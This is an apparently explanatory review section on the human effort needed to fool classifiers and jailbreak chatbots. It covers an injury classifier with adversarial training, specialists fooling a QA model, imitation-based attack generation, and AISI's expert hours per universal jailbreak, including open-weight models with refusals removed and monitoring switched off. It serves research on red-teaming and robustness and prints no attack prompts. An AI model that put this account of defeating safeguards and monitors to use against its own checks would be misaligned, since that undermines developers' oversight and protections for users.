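| Final, without tool | 44 | 31–67 | 733 |

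Adversarial training doubled the time people took to find an adversarial example with the tool and multiplied it by 2.2 without the tool (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). The tool cut the time by 35% on the baseline classifier and by 41% on the final one. If an attacker got the tool just as the defender finished adversarial training, the attacker's time per example would therefore rise from 20 minutes to 26.

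The larger experiment, in which contractors used the tool, ran for 14 days. Each contractor attacked a different classifier each day, in random order and without knowing which one it was. Other people checked every snippet and found that 84% contained an injury. People disagreed about 10.2% of these snippets, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones.

Even the baseline took several times as long to fool as the models in Adversarial NLI. One likely reason is that Ziegler and colleagues set a very strict threshold. The classifier blocked any continuation with an injury score above about 0.2%, which meant blocking about a quarter of harmless ones too. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, since the system could generate another sentence. A developer can therefore make adversarial examples harder to find by setting a stricter threshold, without further training, as long as false alarms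 do little harm.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The baseline and the final classifier each missed two of 2,447 injuries in a test of 100,033 snippets. With so few failures, the test could not have detected a modest improvement.

The same data show that searching for failures on purpose can find them much faster than waiting for them to turn up. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that about three in 100,000 continuations that got past the baseline contained an injury. If reading each one takes ten seconds (an invented figure), finding an injury by reading at random would take about 93 hours, whereas a contractor with the tool found one in 13 minutes.

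The failures that remained after training tended to be milder. The worst example against the baseline mentioned a character's only remaining hand, while the worst against the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died. But this comparison rests on one researcher's ratings of just ten examples per classifier. When members of the team attacked the classifiers, they used different approaches from the contractors and found more blatant injuries. The 26-minute figure therefore applies to these contractors and their methods, and a more inventive attacker might have found serious failures sooner.

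Examples that fooled the final classifier worked almost as well on the earlier classifiers. This suggests that the training removed some existing failures without creating many new ones. It doesn't show whether another 18,900 snippets would double the time again.

### Specialists against a fixed model

Crowdworkers need little training for these tasks, but specialists have also tried them. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe trying to fool a question-answering model themselves. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language technology. They wrote 100 questions about short passages, and 45 fooled the model, a count made before any independent check.

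Someone working alone needed 25 minutes and 37 seconds per success. Pairs needed 46 minutes of combined working time per success, and groups of three needed an hour and 14 minutes. At the solo rate, 1,000 successes would take 427 hours.

Pairs fooled the model with 51% of their questions, compared with 43% for people working alone, but each question took two people's time. The researchers often disagreed about which questions would work, and their confidence ratings correlated only weakly to moderately. They still recommend working in pairs because it made the task less tedious.

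Some of the time went into successes that the software didn't count. The software marked the model's answer as correct if it shared enough words with the right one. For instance, when the right answer was a sequel to the film "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", the software accepted the film's title alone. The researchers found ten such cases, and counting them as successes reduces the solo time to about 21 minutes.

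The comparison with Adversarial NLI's few minutes is therefore loose. The tasks and models differ, the specialists' sessions included discussion, and 45 successes are a small sample. The specialists' results do show that practice can make a model easier to fool when the model stays the same. In the solo sessions, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from zero in the first session to 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three. The much larger group in Wallace and colleagues' control condition showed no such trend, perhaps because many workers took part and each wrote relatively few sentences.

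### Stretching a small set of human examples

Writing adversarial examples by hand takes a long time, so researchers have tried to generate more from the ones they have. The simplest method is paraphrasing. Ziegler and colleagues asked GPT-3 to rewrite hand-written snippets with new names and details but the same events, and kept the paraphrases that the classifier still failed to flag.

Many paraphrases no longer described an injury. People found one in 21% of the paraphrases in the training set, compared with 46% of the hand-written snippets. There were more than eight times as many paraphrases as originals, but they contained only about four times as many real adversarial examples, roughly 2,600 compared with 690. People also had to label all 12,514 paraphrases. With this method, people mostly read instead of writing, which is quicker, but a paraphrase that keeps the same events mostly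 repeats an idea that a contractor already had.

In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to imitate the attack sentences that workers wrote in round one of Adversarial NLI. The model then produced new sentences about the same passages. The researchers trained a BERT classifier on the human and imitated sentences and tested it on human sentences from all three rounds. One version of the method imitates the sentences directly, while the other also uses a small classifier to steer each new word towards the intended label.

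| Added to the human sentences | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 2 | Accuracy, round 3 | Generated sentences with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% | – |
| Automatic word swaps | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% | 51% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% | 39% |
| Steered imitation | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% | 78% |

The automatic word swaps came from TextFooler, a popular attack program. They fooled the classifiers more often than the imitated sentences did, but training on them lowered accuracy in two of the three rounds. Training on many easily generated adversarial examples therefore doesn't necessarily protect a model against human attackers.

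Imitation helped on the later rounds, which the imitator had never seen. The gain of about 11 percentage points looks smaller next to the 33% a classifier would get by guessing. Direct imitation also helped, which is odd because 61% of its sentences had the wrong label, and Sinha and colleagues say this needs further investigation.

Like paraphrasing, imitation has a problem with diversity. One human-written sentence stated that the population of Nassau County had increased from 2010 to 2016, and another mentioned the Crystal Mountain Resort. The steered imitator combined them into a claim that the population of Crystal Mountain had increased from 2010 to 2016. Sinha and colleagues describe the method as remixing phrases from earlier attacks. They suggest that repeating a trick in slightly different settings may help the classifier learn it, but a remix is unlikely to reveal a kind of failure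 that no worker had found.

An imitator also needs a fair number of human sentences to learn from. When it had 500 or fewer, the classifier lost accuracy in rounds one and two. With about 1,000, the classifier gained four percentage points in round two and almost seven in round three. At 59 seconds per sentence, 1,000 sentences take only about 16 hours to write. But the classifier in this test had already trained on all 16,900 sentences from round one, so the experiment doesn't show that 1,000 would be enough without that earlier training.

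Most of those 16,900 sentences had not fooled the original model, which suggests that a developer should keep failed attempts too. But Nie and colleagues found that verified examples were much more useful for training than these attempts, whose labels nobody had checked.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might adapt, but they didn't ask people to attack the improved classifiers. Higher accuracy on old attacks doesn't show that people would need longer to find new ones.

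Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the human writer entirely with a language model, but gave up. They had no automatic way to check whether a snippet really contained an injury. If a language model had detected injuries more accurately than the classifier, they would have used it to build a better classifier. Instead, they trained two classifiers on different data and rewarded the attacking model for snippets on which the two disagreed. These disagreements often came from one classifier raising a false alarm rather than missing an injury, and the attacking model kept producing similar snippets.

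The rewriting attack from the previous section also uses a language model. It did better against chatbots, but it relies on a judge model to detect when an attempt has succeeded.

### Expert hours per jailbreak

The searches that take people the most effort target chatbots whose developers have added several layers of protection. Specialists at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test such systems before and after release. They look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, states that the specialists found one in every system they tested. The jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as comparable systems without safeguards.

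In tests, finding a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse took ten minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later, a roughly 40-fold increase. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI's testing team, gives similar gaps between systems and between topics.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
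| Recent systems from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One system, other harmful requests and biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

The time it takes to break a single system varies between topics by almost as much as the 40-fold increase over six months. Developers have concentrated on preventing biological misuse, partly by adding separate models that monitor conversations for it. The time needed on one topic is therefore a poor guide to the time needed on another.

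When a model's weights are public, attackers can remove its trained refusals and switch off the monitoring, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies already downloaded. The summary published with the talk describes such models as 15 times easier to break than closed systems.

The 40-fold figure also compares two different activities. The experts broke the earlier system with an attack that someone else had already made public, and the ten minutes don't include the time that person spent discovering it. They had to develop a new attack for the later system. The figure correctly describes how long an expert needed at the time of each test, but it would shrink if it included the time spent on the original discovery. If the later attack became public, breaking the same unrepaired system might also take only minutes. Davies calls the time to break a system "a pretty rough metric".

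The time needed to find a universal jailbreak is also not comparable with the minutes per example in the crowdsourced datasets, because an attacker can reuse the jailbreak. If it takes seven hours to find and then works on 1,000 requests, the search comes to about 25 seconds per request. A dataset of the resulting answers would mostly document a single weakness, which the developer might fix as soon as the testers reported it. AISI's team does report its findings, and Davies mentions working with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix a number of attacks.

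AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that a compliant answer may be wrong or useless to a beginner, so the number of hours doesn't directly measure danger.

More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. AISI and the company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition to attack a range of models. AISI then compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge and reasoning. The GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the large improvements in robustness to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and additional training. Larger Qwen2.5 chatbots did resist attacks better in Howe and colleagues' tests, but those models all came from one developer, and safeguards can differ greatly between developers.

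Attackers also improve. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks, and he expects attacks to become more complex where determined people keep trying. The hours his team needs therefore depend on its skill as well as on the system. If the experts who spent seven hours on the later system were more skilled than they were during the earlier test, the difference in hours understates how much the safeguards improved.
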